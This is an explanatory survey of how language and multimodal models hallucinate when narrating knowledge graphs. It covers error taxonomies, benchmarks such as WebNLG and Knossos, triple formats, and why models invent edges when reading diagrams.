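# Factual hallucination when language models narrate knowledge graphs

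## What it means to narrate a knowledge graph, and what counts as an error

A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by labelled relations. An entity can be a person, a place, an artwork, a date or a number, and a relation is a link such as "birthplace" or "author". A relation and the two entities it joins form a triple, written in the order subject, relation, object, as in (Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw). Triples form a network because the object of one is often the subject of another. *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (Axelsson and Skantze, 2023) traces the idea of storing human knowledge this way to the early 1970s, though it became important only when Google and its competitors adopted it in the early 2010s. Wikidata, which the Wikimedia Foundation runs and anyone can edit, is a large public example.

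Few people want to read triples. NFDI4Culture, a German consortium for cultural-heritage data, maintains a graph of about 150 million of them, covering artworks, musical sources, inscriptions, historical events and related people and places. To query it usefully, a user must first learn how its makers modelled the data, and Tietz, Schrade and colleagues (2026) report in *From Queries to Narratives* that many researchers and practitioners are unwilling to do this. They instead offer prose "data stories" in which each claim rests on a query that the reader can rerun. An investigator who keeps a chart of people, companies and payments has a similar need when turning it into a written case summary. Chat assistants and recommender systems also draw facts from graphs and have to phrase them for a user. Axelsson and Skantze had earlier used a language model to turn triples into speech for a robot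 presenter.

Language models narrate knowledge graphs fluently, but the text can contain connections, dates or attributions that are not in the graph, and a reader who has only the text cannot tell them from the rest. Hallucination here means content that contradicts the supplied graph or is not supported by it.

### Verbalisation and elaboration

In the narrower version of the task, verbalisation, the writer puts the supplied triples into sentences and adds nothing else. *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three triples about the astronaut John E Blaha, giving his birth date, his birthplace (San Antonio) and his occupation (fighter pilot). The paper's example sentence names him once, uses a single "born" for both birth facts, and turns the occupation relation into "worked as". The writer can therefore choose the wording and sentence structure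 but not the content.

For the 2020 edition of the same challenge, described in *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task*, Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues (2020) asked human raters whether each text described all the relations in the data, whether it described only those relations, and whether it gave each one the right subject and object. These questions amount to a definition of narrating a graph well.

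Rewording a relation can change its content. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, found models rendering the relation "club" as "plays for", "largest city" as "county seat", and "language" as "official language". Each phrase reads like a natural paraphrase but adds meaning that the original relation lacks, since a county's largest city, for example, need not be its seat.

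Elaboration is the wider task of writing a fuller account around the supplied triples, such as a story, a caption or an explanation. Suppose a museum gives a model five triples about Marie Curie and asks for a wall label. The museum expects more than a list of five facts, but it has not specified whether the label may mention her Nobel Prizes if they are not in the graph, explain what radioactivity is, or describe the laboratory. Two careful graders could therefore mark the same label quite differently without either making a mistake.

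*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the same disagreement. A model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Summarisation researchers would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, but researchers who work on general-knowledge question answering would not, because it is true.

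They resolve this by making the hidden assumptions explicit. Every judgement of hallucination presupposes a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of that world bears on the input) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). Given these, a truth function T labels each claim in a text as true, false or unknown. An output y is a hallucination if and only if T labels at least one claim in C(y) as false, where C(y) is the set of claims that a reader can find in y.

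In the wall label example, whether a correct sentence about the Nobel Prizes counts as true depends on the reference world. If that world is the graph plus general knowledge, the sentence is true. If it is the graph alone, the sentence is presumably unknown, because the graph contains nothing about prizes, though one could argue that it is false if the graph is stipulated to be complete. Liu and colleagues do not automatically count unknown claims as hallucinations. Research on turning data into text generally does count them as errors, and the wider definition given above follows that practice. That definition suits verbalisation well. For elaboration, it is fair only if the request sets limits on what may be added, for example by ruling out everything beyond the supplied facts or by allowing background as long as the writer marks it.

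Researchers do not always explicitly tell the model to leave out facts that are not in the graph. Axelsson and Skantze told their model to express only what it was given. Priyanka and colleagues used a prompt that forbids explanations and commentary but has no explicit rule about outside facts.

### The Marie Curie example

*XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) includes a small example that shows most of the ways a text can depart from its graph. The XQDT method compares a graph with a text triple by triple, and its labels are also used to calculate a numerical score. The graph in the example has five triples about Marie Curie. In the two-sentence text, she is born in Krakow in 1867, moves to Paris, researches radioactivity and discovers radium with her husband, Pierre Curie.

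| Fact | In the graph | In the text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | Warsaw | Krakow | Contradicted |
| Birth year | 1867 | 1867 | Correct |
| Field | Radioactivity | Radioactivity | Correct |
| Discovery | Radium | Radium | Correct |
| Death year | 1934 | (nothing) | Omitted |
| Move to Paris | (nothing) | Paris | Added |
| Husband | (nothing) | Pierre Curie | Added |

Curie did move to Paris, and Pierre was her husband, but both additions are unsupported because neither follows from the five triples. The model must get them from somewhere else.

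The number of errors in a text depends partly on how finely one divides its sentences into claims. One could count a third addition here, since a joint discovery is a different claim from a marriage, and the graph lists only Marie as the discoverer of radium. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues also need a rule for when a triple has changed too much to be recognisable. If the text changes one element of a triple, or swaps subject and object, they label the triple incorrect, as when Confucius's birthplace moves from Shandong to Korea. If two or more elements differ, they label it omitted, reasoning that nobody could recognise the original fact in the sentence. For example, they would label a triple omitted if the graph has Paris as the capital of France and the text has Berlin as the capital of Germany.

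Priyanka and colleagues classify these errors differently, and their examples separate kinds of error that the label "incorrect" groups together. Two of the examples start from a graph about the novel *A Loyal Character Dancer*. Its triples give the novel's country as the United States and list Asian Americans as an ethnic group there.

- **Unsupported addition:** the text has the novel "published in English", which no triple states.
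- **Entity corruption:** the title comes out as "The Loyal Character Dancers". The model has copied a name, date or value wrongly.
- **Contradiction:** in a separate example, the novel *A Severed Wasp* becomes the author of Madeleine L'Engle, who in fact wrote it. The text reverses a triple or conflicts with it.
- **Omission:** the text leaves a triple out.

The Krakow error could go under either of the middle two headings. It is a contradiction in the broad sense because it conflicts with a triple, but Priyanka and colleagues use that word only for wrong or reversed relations and would probably classify an altered place name as entity corruption.

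These differences in vocabulary matter when comparing published error rates. Axelsson and Skantze classified each supplied triple as present, absent or hallucinated, using "hallucinated" only when the text contradicted the triple. They counted inserted information separately. A text that gave the correct birthplace but added Paris and Pierre would therefore have no "hallucinated" triples, and the additions would appear only in the count of inserted information.

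Paris and Pierre are also rather gentle examples, since anyone can look them up. Additions to a graph about obscure or private people are harder to deal with. The following three are made up, people and all, to show what they look like:

- **An invented connection.** The graph links both Anna Keller and Paul Brandt to the University of Graz; the text has it that they "met there".
- **An invented date.** The graph records that Keller founded Linden Press; in the text she founded it "in 1921".
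- **An invented attribution.** The graph lists Brandt as a painter and *Harbour at Dusk* as a painting in the city museum; the text calls it "Brandt's *Harbour at Dusk*".

Each sentence stays close to real triples. Keller and Brandt may well have met in Graz, but the graph would be the same if they had attended forty years apart.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is agreement between the text and the supplied graph, and factuality is agreement between the text and the world. A text can have either without the other. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for hallucination in language models generally, also separates hallucination from factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) argues that judging factuality requires an outside authority, while hallucination can be judged against the evidence the model was supposed to use.

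The two properties vary independently, so there are four combinations.

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the graph** | Curie's birth year, 1867: faithful and factual | The graph wrongly dates the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and the text repeats it: faithful, not factual |
| **Not supported by the graph** | Curie's move to Paris; or 1620 for the battle, when the graph has 2013: factual, not faithful | Curie's birth in Krakow: neither |

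*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) took true triples about Czech and Slovak subjects and replaced some entities with others of the same type, so that the graph became false but still looked normal. One altered triple dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote the historical date, 1620, despite instructions to use only the input and keep every value exactly. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because Kryl had not yet been born. Such cases were not typical. Across all nine models, false graphs lowered the average faithfulness score by only about 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5.

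Writing 1620 may have helped a casual reader, but if the graph is a museum's own catalogue, it leaves the curator with a correct text, a wrong record and nothing to signal the mismatch. The problem is worse for an investigator, because the graph is the evidence, and a silent correction from the model's memory adds a claim to the case summary that no document in the file supports. Another reason to put faithfulness first is that anyone with the graph can check it, while there may be no accessible way to find out whether Keller met Brandt.

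The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination are ambiguous because they have been defined in two ways. In much of the literature, intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, while extrinsic ones can be neither confirmed nor refuted by it. By these definitions, the Krakow example is intrinsic and the Pierre Curie example is extrinsic. *HalluLens* instead calls a hallucination intrinsic if it lacks support in the information supplied with the request, and extrinsic if it lacks support in the model's training data, which makes the Pierre Curie example intrinsic. The terms "contradiction" and "unsupported addition" avoid this ambiguity.

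### The WebNLG benchmark

Much of the measurement in this field relies on one dataset, WebNLG, which pairs small graphs with reference texts, short descriptions written by people. The graphs come from DBpedia, a public knowledge graph built from Wikipedia, and each contains one to seven triples that share entities. Gardent and colleagues released the challenge version in 2017 with 25,298 graph-text pairs from 9,674 distinct graphs in 15 subject categories, including astronauts, airports, food and politicians. The English part has since grown to about 17,000 graphs and 45,000 texts, according to the *web_nlg* data card in GEM, a collection of text-generation benchmarks.

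The texts in the 2017 release average about 23 words, the longest has 80, and two thirds are one sentence long. Roughly 44% of the pairs have a graph of one or two triples, and about a quarter have five to seven.

For the 2020 edition, Castro Ferreira and colleagues collected new English test data, consisting of 1,779 graphs with up to five reference texts each. Half of these graphs belong to three categories absent from the training data (films, scientists and musical works), so a system cannot succeed merely by reusing phrasings it was trained on. They also cleaned about 5,600 of the existing texts, correcting spelling and, in some, adding facts that the original writers had left out.

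Priyanka and colleagues chose WebNLG because its texts match their graphs unusually well, expressing every triple and adding almost nothing. That makes it useful for studying verbalisation, but the dataset has been public since 2017, and Axelsson and Skantze could not rule out that ChatGPT had seen it in training. Another weakness is that its facts come from Wikipedia, whose content language models have learned well.

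The larger limitation is scale. A benchmark of one-sentence descriptions contains no wall labels, case summaries or guided tours, and has no instructions on how much background a writer may add. Priyanka and colleagues expect factual errors, omissions and unsupported additions to become more common as graphs grow larger and more complex, but testing this on report-length texts would require a larger dataset of matched graphs and texts than current benchmarks provide.

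## Graphs given as text: how triples are written out and misread

A language model takes its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A graph has no first or last element, so someone has to write it out as a line of text before a model can narrate it. This step, called linearisation, involves several choices that can affect how the model interprets the facts.

### From graph to prompt

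A program first has to choose the triples. A whole WebNLG graph fits into a prompt, but the NFDI4Culture graph is far too large, so the program selects a subgraph, usually the triples within a step or two of some entity. If the program misses a relevant triple, the model can only omit the fact or supply it from memory. The program then puts the triples in some order, for example grouped by subject, and marks the parts of each one. Priyanka and colleagues put a letter in angle brackets before each part: H for head (the subject), R for relation and T for tail (the object). Finally, someone adds an instruction explaining the notation and the task.

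The invented people from the previous section show what happens to the structure. Three triples about them might become this line:

> (Anna Keller, educated at, University of Graz), (Paul Brandt, educated at, University of Graz), (Anna Keller, founder of, Linden Press)

The line keeps every name and relation in the graph but leaves implicit several things that a drawing makes obvious. A drawing would show the University of Graz as a single point where two lines meet, whereas the text names it twice and the model has to infer that both mentions mean the same place. That is easy here, but the same inference would merge two different women called Anna Keller unless the text also included identifiers.

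In text, only the order of the names shows the direction of a relation. "Founder of" reads correctly from left to right, but a label such as "mother" between two names does not show which of them is the mother. Axelsson and Skantze relabelled the "mother" and "child" relations in their Wikidata experiment. Paths are also implicit. Brandt connects to Linden Press through the university and then Keller, but no single triple contains that route.

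A missing edge is the hardest thing to see in the line. No edge joins Keller and Brandt directly, and nothing in the text marks its absence. The text also doesn't show whether the list is complete, so the missing edge could mean that the two never met or that nobody recorded their meeting. The sentence "they met there" adds a link that the list doesn't contain.

A minimal prompt can lead to cruder misreadings. Priyanka and colleagues first gave GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, little more than the request "Generate text from graph". The model often took the markers for names and wrote about "Entity H" and "Entity T". Given a triple linking the footballer Abel Hernandez to the Uruguay national team by the relation "club", it wrote that Hernandez "is a club for" the team. The sentence follows the triple's order but makes no sense. A longer prompt that explained the markers removed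 these errors. However, that prompt also describes relations as undirected and asks for the most natural phrasing. This is harmless for a footballer and a team, since only one direction is plausible, but for two painters joined by "influenced by", both directions would sound natural.

A language model can change the meaning of even a single triple when it writes it as a sentence. *OMNIA* (2026), a paper on filling gaps in knowledge graphs, reports that a simple request to turn a triple into a sentence changed the meaning of 8% of 500 candidate triples, while a more explicit prompt changed none.

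### Do bare triples ground a model weakly?

One argument holds that triples are a poor way to ground a model, that is, to make its output depend on the supplied facts. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a triple linking Einstein to the violin by the relation "played_instrument". The triple mentions the violin once, with no context, whereas a paragraph on the same subject would probably name it more than once and surround it with related words, each of which makes the fact easier for the model to carry into its output.

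The argument assumes a common account of how these models work, in which attention heads move information between positions in the text, while feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, store much of what the model learned in training. Both contribute to the choice of each word. If the supplied fact is only weakly represented, stored associations have more influence on that choice, and the model is more likely to write what is usually true of such people or places.

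Research on conflicts between prompts and memory gives this some indirect support. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier experiments where the supplied text contradicted what the model had learned. When researchers only swapped one name for another, models kept their stored answer 47% of the time. When researchers supplied a fluent passage supporting the false answer, models followed it 96% of the time, and with 50 to 100 passages, models kept the stored answer in fewer than 4% of cases. These figures come from separate experiments with different models, and they compare kinds of prose rather than prose with triples.

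A direct comparison, however, favored triples over prose. In *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions about Wikipedia passages, giving them either the passage or its existing human-written triples in random order. On questions needing one fact, GPT-4 scored 75% from the triples and 59% from the passages. On questions needing three, it scored 25% and 18%. All five models did better with triples, both on these passages and on biomedical abstracts. In the two models whose attention they measured, the words of the answer also received a larger share of attention in triples than in machine-written prose.

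The comparison favours triples somewhat, because Dai and colleagues built their questions from those same triples. Question answering also depends on finding one name quickly, which is easier in a short list without filler. A narrator must instead join the facts together, and a list of triples lacks the joining words. The argument about isolated facts therefore remains plausible for narration, but it is a hypothesis, and the best evidence on question answering contradicts its simple version.

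### Attention and alignment inside the model

Li and colleagues tested their explanation by looking inside a model while it answered questions about films from the MetaQA dataset. They used only questions that need a single fact (one "hop" in the graph), and for each they supplied 20 triples that included the answer. If the question asks for the genre of *Titanic*, the triple (Titanic, hasGenre, Romance) forms the shortest path from question to answer. The rest are neighbouring triples, such as the one naming the film's director.

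Path Reliance Degree (PRD) is the attention that the model pays to the shortest-path triples minus the attention it pays to everything else:

$$\mathrm{PRD}=\frac{1}{L\,H\,|A|}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i\in A}\left(\alpha_{l,h,i,S}-\alpha_{l,h,i,\bar S}\right)$$

Here *L* is the number of layers, *H* the number of attention heads in each, and *A* the set of tokens in the answer. *S* contains the tokens of the shortest-path triples, and *S̄* contains all the others. Each α is the share of attention from head *h* in layer *l* that falls on one of those sets while the model produces answer token *i*. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means attention is concentrated on the path.

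Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) measures whether the model's internal state resembles the supplied facts as it writes:

$$\mathrm{SAS}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{i}\cos(\mathbf{h}_t,\mathbf{g}_i)$$

The vector **h**ₜ is the model's state for answer token *t*, taken near the last layer, and *T* is the number of answer tokens. The vector **g**ᵢ comes from running triple *i* through the same model and averaging the states. The cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point the same way. Each answer token is compared with a set of triples containing the path and selected neighbours, and gets the score of its best match. SAS is the average of these scores over the answer.

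The main analysis covered 5,000 answers from Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Wrong answers had moderately lower alignment (0.60 standard deviations) and slightly higher path reliance (0.18). Both measures are poor predictors of whether a single answer is correct, since their correlations with correctness were 0.15 and −0.05.

Li and colleagues then split the answers at the median of each measure. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on questions that need two facts, and renamed PRD "Structural Shortcut Reliance". The percentages below are the share of answers labelled as hallucinated.

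| Path reliance | Alignment | One-hop questions | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% |

Low alignment goes with more errors on both one-hop and two-hop questions, whether path reliance is high or low. The link between path reliance and errors is less consistent. When alignment is low, high path reliance goes with fewer errors on one-hop questions but many more on two-hop questions. It is also unclear why relying on the path should count as a shortcut on one-hop questions, where the path is the single triple that states the answer.

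The 2025 study also trained a classifier to detect hallucinated answers, using Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba. It reports the classifier's performance as AUC, the chance that the classifier rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be hallucinated than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information given to the detector | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
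|---|---|---|
| Path reliance only | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Alignment only | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Both | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Both, plus surface features | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The surface features include the length of the answer, repetition, and the number of commas and question marks. Most of the detector's success therefore depends on these features. Without them, it does worse on Llama 2 than the best existing method in the comparison, which scored 0.69. The 2026 follow-up attributes AUCs of 0.8328 and 0.8506 to the two internal measures alone, but the 2025 study reports the same figures for the version with surface features. The lower pair, 0.66 and 0.67, is the safer estimate for the internal measures alone. Even the full detector caught only about half of Llama 2's wrong answers, and 44% of the answers it flagged were right.

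It is doubtful how much of this applies to narration. Both studies count an answer as hallucinated if it shares too few words with the expected one. A model that names the director when asked for the writer would count as hallucinating, even though the director is in the graph. The models are small and mostly old, although the follow-up found the same general pattern in Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The follow-up also describes its analysis as observational. Showing that weak alignment causes errors would require changing the models' internal states and checking whether the answers change.

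PRD also needs a question and a known answer to define the shortest path. A request to describe a graph has neither, and every triple is supposed to matter. SAS would transfer more easily, since one could compare each word of a wall label with its nearest triple. But it might miss additions that stay close to a real fact. For example, the model's internal state for "founded Linden Press in 1921" could closely resemble the founding triple even though the date is invented.

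### Formats, relation names and order

Other researchers vary the text without changing the model. *KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on graphs of 200 edges written in five formats, with questions about which edges exist, how many an entity has, and how two entities connect. Format changed overall performance by up to 17.5 percentage points. A plain list of edges and a simple nested format (structured JSON) did well on average, while two semantic-web formats, full of web addresses and declarations, did worst. The best format differed between models.

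A newer experiment suggests that much of the difference comes from the names of the relations. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, wrote subgraphs of 50 Wikidata triples in seven formats for six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five formats gave relations readable names, such as "award received". The other two gave only Wikidata's codes, so the model had to know that P166 means "award received". On one-hop questions, scores (word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1) varied by 0.234 across all seven formats but by only 0.021 among the five with readable names. Length did not explain the gap, since the longest format was among the best. Canedo did not test the two weaker formats with names added, so their syntax may also contribute, but adding the names is an easy precaution.

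Canedo's most useful measurement for narration is how often models quoted triples that matched nothing in the supplied graph. The models had to quote the triples they relied on. About 10% of quotations were unmatched when triples were written as plain word strings ("Sungkyunkwan University country South Korea"), and about 20% in RDF/XML, one of the two formats that use codes. Turtle, a compact notation with readable names in comments, produced the best answers of all seven formats but also had a 20% rate of unmatched quotations. A model can therefore answer correctly and still misreport the graph. Some unmatched quotations may be scoring errors, though. Canedo's program at first rejected correct quotations in a database notation called Cypher, and fixing it cut that format's rate from 31% to 16%. When he ran the same check on Turtle, scoring errors did not account for its rate.

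The order of the triples made almost no difference in Canedo's experiments. Grouping the triples needed for the answer, rather than scattering them at random, changed the average score by 0.006, and the effect was similarly small with 200 triples. Dai and colleagues had found that sorting triples by relevance to the question helped the small Vicuna models but not ChatGPT on most of their data. Order made a small difference in a related task, writing formal rules for software diagrams. In *Why Do LLMs Fail at OCL Generation?* (2026), GPT-5 made 11 errors in following links when the text listed the classes first and 14 when it traced the diagram branch by branch.

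These tests mostly ask for one fact or a short chain of facts. A narrator often has to gather many, and the layout of the text has a clearer effect on that task. Markowitz and colleagues asked which entity had the most edges, and models did much better when counting outgoing edges than incoming ones. The formats group triples by subject, so an entity's outgoing edges are listed together while its incoming edges are scattered. Accuracy also fell as the count rose, from more than 80% when the count was one to only about 10% once it was much above four. Those models date from 2024, and current ones probably count better. But in an investigator's graph of payments, each payer is the subject of its own triple, so the payments to one company are scattered through the text, and a sentence such as "the company received money from six firms" depends on collecting them all.

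## Graphs given as pictures: how multimodal models guess the edges

Some graphs exist only as pictures, such as an investigator's photograph of a whiteboard covered in companies and payments, or a museum's printed diagram of who taught whom. Multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, can write about such a picture directly. But they must first recover the triples from the image, and they read lines far less reliably than names.

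### How a misread line becomes a false sentence

A node is usually a compact shape with a name in it. An edge is a thin line that may run across the whole page, past other nodes and over other lines. To get the fact right, the model must identify the nodes at both ends of that line. It can make a different kind of error at each step of reading the drawing.

| What the model must do | Typical failure | Error in the text |
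|---|---|---|
| Find every node | It misses one in a crowded corner | Omission of every triple involving that node |
| Read the labels | "Keller" becomes "Kepler" | Entity corruption |
| Follow each line to both ends | It stops at a neighbouring node | An invented connection, and omission of the real one |
| Read the arrowhead | It swaps source and target | Contradiction: the pupil teaches the teacher |
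| Tell a crossing from a connection | It turns onto the other line where two cross | An invented connection |
| Match each relation label to its line | It takes the label of the next line | The right pair with the wrong relation |

Suppose the line from Anna Keller to Linden Press crosses the line from Paul Brandt to the University of Graz. A model that follows the wrong line after the crossing may write that Brandt founded Linden Press. Every name in that sentence is correct, and a reader can't detect the error from the wording.

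That mistake starts from a line in the picture, but a model can also report an edge without following any line, by guessing from how things with those two names are usually connected.

### The 2024 experiment on background knowledge

In *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2024) tested whether models read diagrams or guess what they show. They generated simple diagrams of two to nine everyday words joined by random arrows that didn't cross other words. Nine models answered multiple-choice questions with four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The models averaged 87.5% when asked which of four words appeared in a diagram, but only 58.9% when asked which of four pairs an arrow connected. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 99.2% on words and 76.6% on pairs.

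The researchers next allowed arrows only between words with similar vectors (a cosine similarity above 0.5) in Word2Vec, an older method that turns words into vectors according to how people use them. The resulting pairs made some real-world sense, and all nine models recognised them more often.

| Model | Arrows between random words | Arrows between related words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.6% | 82.8% |
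| GPT-4V | 61.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.5% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 70.3% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 55.2% | 73.3% |
| Average of all nine | 58.9% | 70.9% |

Hou and colleagues attribute the 12-point gain to a shortcut in which the models recognise the words and use background knowledge to pick the likely pair. Their results on counting questions fit this explanation, because knowing that two words belong together is little help in guessing a number. When asked how many entities connect to a given word, the models averaged 52.6% on the random diagrams and 53.3% on the related ones.

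A small test on a real food web gives more direct evidence than accuracy figures of which parts of a picture a model used. With the arrows in place, GPT-4o named the right predator for an animal and gave a count of the food chains. It gave the same two answers when the researchers erased every arrow, and again when they replaced the original arrows with random ones, which made both answers wrong. The test covered only one diagram and one model from 2024, but the result is hard to explain if GPT-4o was reading the arrows.

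### Why the shortcut invents edges

The shortcut is easier to see as a calculation, though a model need not carry it out explicitly. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an edge exists, given the picture, are

$$\frac{P(\text{edge}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{no edge}\mid\text{image})}=\frac{P(\text{edge})}{P(\text{no edge})}\times\frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{edge})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{no edge})}$$

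The first factor on the right is how common such a connection is, which sets the expectation before the model looks at the drawing. The second is the evidence in the drawing. This evidence is strong enough to overrule the expectation if the model reads lines well, but if it reads them badly, the second factor stays close to 1 and the expectation determines the answer.

In an example with made-up numbers, a model is shown a food web with no arrow between the fox and the rabbit. Food webs usually have an arrow between these two animals, so the prior odds of one are 9 to 1. The model detects lines so poorly that it is only three times as likely to register a blank space when there is no arrow as when there is one. Multiplying the prior odds by 1/3 gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of an arrow that isn't there. In most textbook food webs the arrow would be there, so the same reliance on the prior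 raises the model's score.

When a graph is about private people, the model can't fall back on remembered facts about them. It has learned nothing about Paul Brandt or *Harbour at Dusk*, but it has learned a lot about painters and paintings. If the drawing contains both with no line between them, the model is still likely to write "Brandt painted *Harbour at Dusk*", because it guesses from how painters and paintings are usually related instead of reading what the graph records in this case. Guessing this way would also tend to miss surprising links, which are often the reason an investigator drew the chart.

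Models have less need to guess when triples are given as text, because they can copy the names and the relation. When Kochelka and colleagues supplied false triples as text, faithfulness barely fell.

### Node scores and edge scores in 2026

A model needs every edge to describe a graph fully, but multiple-choice questions test only a few. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TopoAgent*, asked models to write out the complete graph in a diagram. Their benchmark, TopoBench-180, has 180 diagrams from textbooks, the web and other sources. It scores edges by precision, the share of reported edges that are right, and recall, the share of real edges that the model reported. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

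GPT-4o scored 93.3 for nodes on the diagrams with arrows, most of which are of the food-web type. Its edge precision was 37.8 and its recall 30.0, so on average more than 60% of the arrows it reported did not exist in that direction, and it missed 70% of the real ones. A reversed arrow counts as both an invented edge and a missed one. A narration based on that reading would name nearly every node correctly but get most of the relationships wrong.

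Models improved a great deal over the next two years. Many of the same researchers generated 19,200 diagrams in six domains for *Knossos and Ariadne* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The diagrams average about 13 nodes and 23 edges. A program creates each graph before drawing it, so the correct answer is known exactly. The scores below are F1 on 1,200 test diagrams. Ariadne is the researchers' own system, here built on a small open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

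| | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 | Ariadne |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nodes, all domains** | 96.8 | 97.4 | 97.8 |
| **Edges, all domains** | 81.1 | 70.4 | 91.6 |
| Edges: food webs | 61.9 | 54.7 | 87.2 |
| Edges: circuits | 77.0 | 56.9 | 86.4 |
| Edges: workflows | 80.5 | 85.6 | 95.5 |
| Edges: map routes | 86.6 | 77.5 | 89.3 |
| Edges: natural processes | 89.6 | 96.5 | 97.8 |
| Edges: networks | 91.0 | 51.1 | 93.5 |

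GPT-4o scored 41.2 for edges on the same test. GPT-5.6 roughly doubled that score, but the gap between nodes and edges remains. F1 doesn't separate invented edges from missed ones, but if GPT-5.6 made both errors equally often, about one in five of its reported edges would be wrong, or four in an average diagram.

The results also suggest that most of GPT-5.6's difficulty lies in working out which nodes a line joins. Its score fell from 94.4 on simple diagrams to 76.8 on difficult ones, which have more nodes, denser connections and more crossings. It did somewhat worse when several lines joined the same pair of nodes (82.1 against 86.0). Arrow direction made almost no difference, at least on map routes, where it scored 86.7 on both directed and two-way diagrams. Once it has joined the right two nodes, it rarely mistakes the relation. In the three domains where a legend defines relation types,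 it scored 84.0 when the type had to be right as well, compared with an average of 84.4 for edges alone.

Ariadne first lists the nodes, then predicts the edges leaving about three of them at a time, and merges the results. After training on 18,000 Knossos diagrams, it raised the underlying model's edge score from 46.1 to 91.6. But much of that gain depends on familiarity with the drawing style. On 162 of the real diagrams in TopoBench-180, this version of Ariadne scored 68.6 for the web-style ones and 53.2 for networks, against 80.3 and 68.7 for GPT-5.6. Errors in its node list caused part of the loss, but its edge predictor averaged only 78.2 even when given a perfect list. With GPT-5.6, splitting the task this way lowered the edge score on Knossos from 81.1 to 77.1.

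Neither benchmark tests whether the newer models still guess from background knowledge. GPT-5.6 did much better on real web-style diagrams (80.3) than on generated food webs (61.9), where a program chose the links. Guessing from background knowledge would produce this gap, but so would denser drawings or an unfamiliar style. Repeating the 2024 comparison on newer models, with the number of arrows and the layout held constant, would be a cleaner test.

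### Describing a graph from its image

Models have to write descriptions in only one of these benchmarks. *Structured and Abstractive Reasoning on Multi-modal Relational Knowledge Images* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pictures of small pieces of three public knowledge graphs. Each picture shows up to nine entities, with photographs and short text, joined by labelled arrows. In four of the eight tasks, the model has to count the entities, relations, photographs or triples, and in a fifth it has to describe the whole subgraph briefly. In the other three, it has to spot an entity that doesn't belong or fill in a missing entity or relation.

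The counting scores below are the percentage of answers that were exactly right. Another model scored the descriptions by comparing each one with a reference description. None of the tested models had special training for these tasks.

| Model | Entities counted | Relations counted | Triples counted | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.8 | 56.3 | 34.5 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 72.0 | 88.0 | 48.6 | 81.3 |
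| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 6.1 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 68.6 |

(An appendix table attaches the GPT-4o figures to a different model, but the main results and the discussion both give them to GPT-4o.)

GPT-4o got the number of triples wrong about two times in three but still received 82 for its descriptions. The miscounts don't prove that the descriptions were wrong, since a model can identify items and still count them incorrectly. But the description score doesn't measure faithfulness either. It compares each description with a reference written by a language model that had the subgraph as text, and a fluent description of the right entities may closely resemble that reference while containing a false link. In three cases that Zhang and colleagues examined, models without the full training wrote reasoning full of entities and relations that had nothing to do with the image.

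Their remedy was a training method that rewards a model for more than the right final answer. The total reward is

$$r=\omega\,r_{\text{acc}}+(1-\omega)\,r_{\text{know}}$$

where *r*<sub>acc</sub> is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, *r*<sub>know</sub> is the share of the graph's entities that the output names, and ω sets the balance. With this and an earlier round of training on worked answers, Qwen2.5-VL 7B went from 13.1 to 41.1 on counting triples and from 68.6 to 77.2 on descriptions. For narration the reward has an obvious hole, because it checks names and not edges. A text that names all nine entities and invents every connection between them would receive the full *r*<sub>know</sub>.

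### Visual perception more generally

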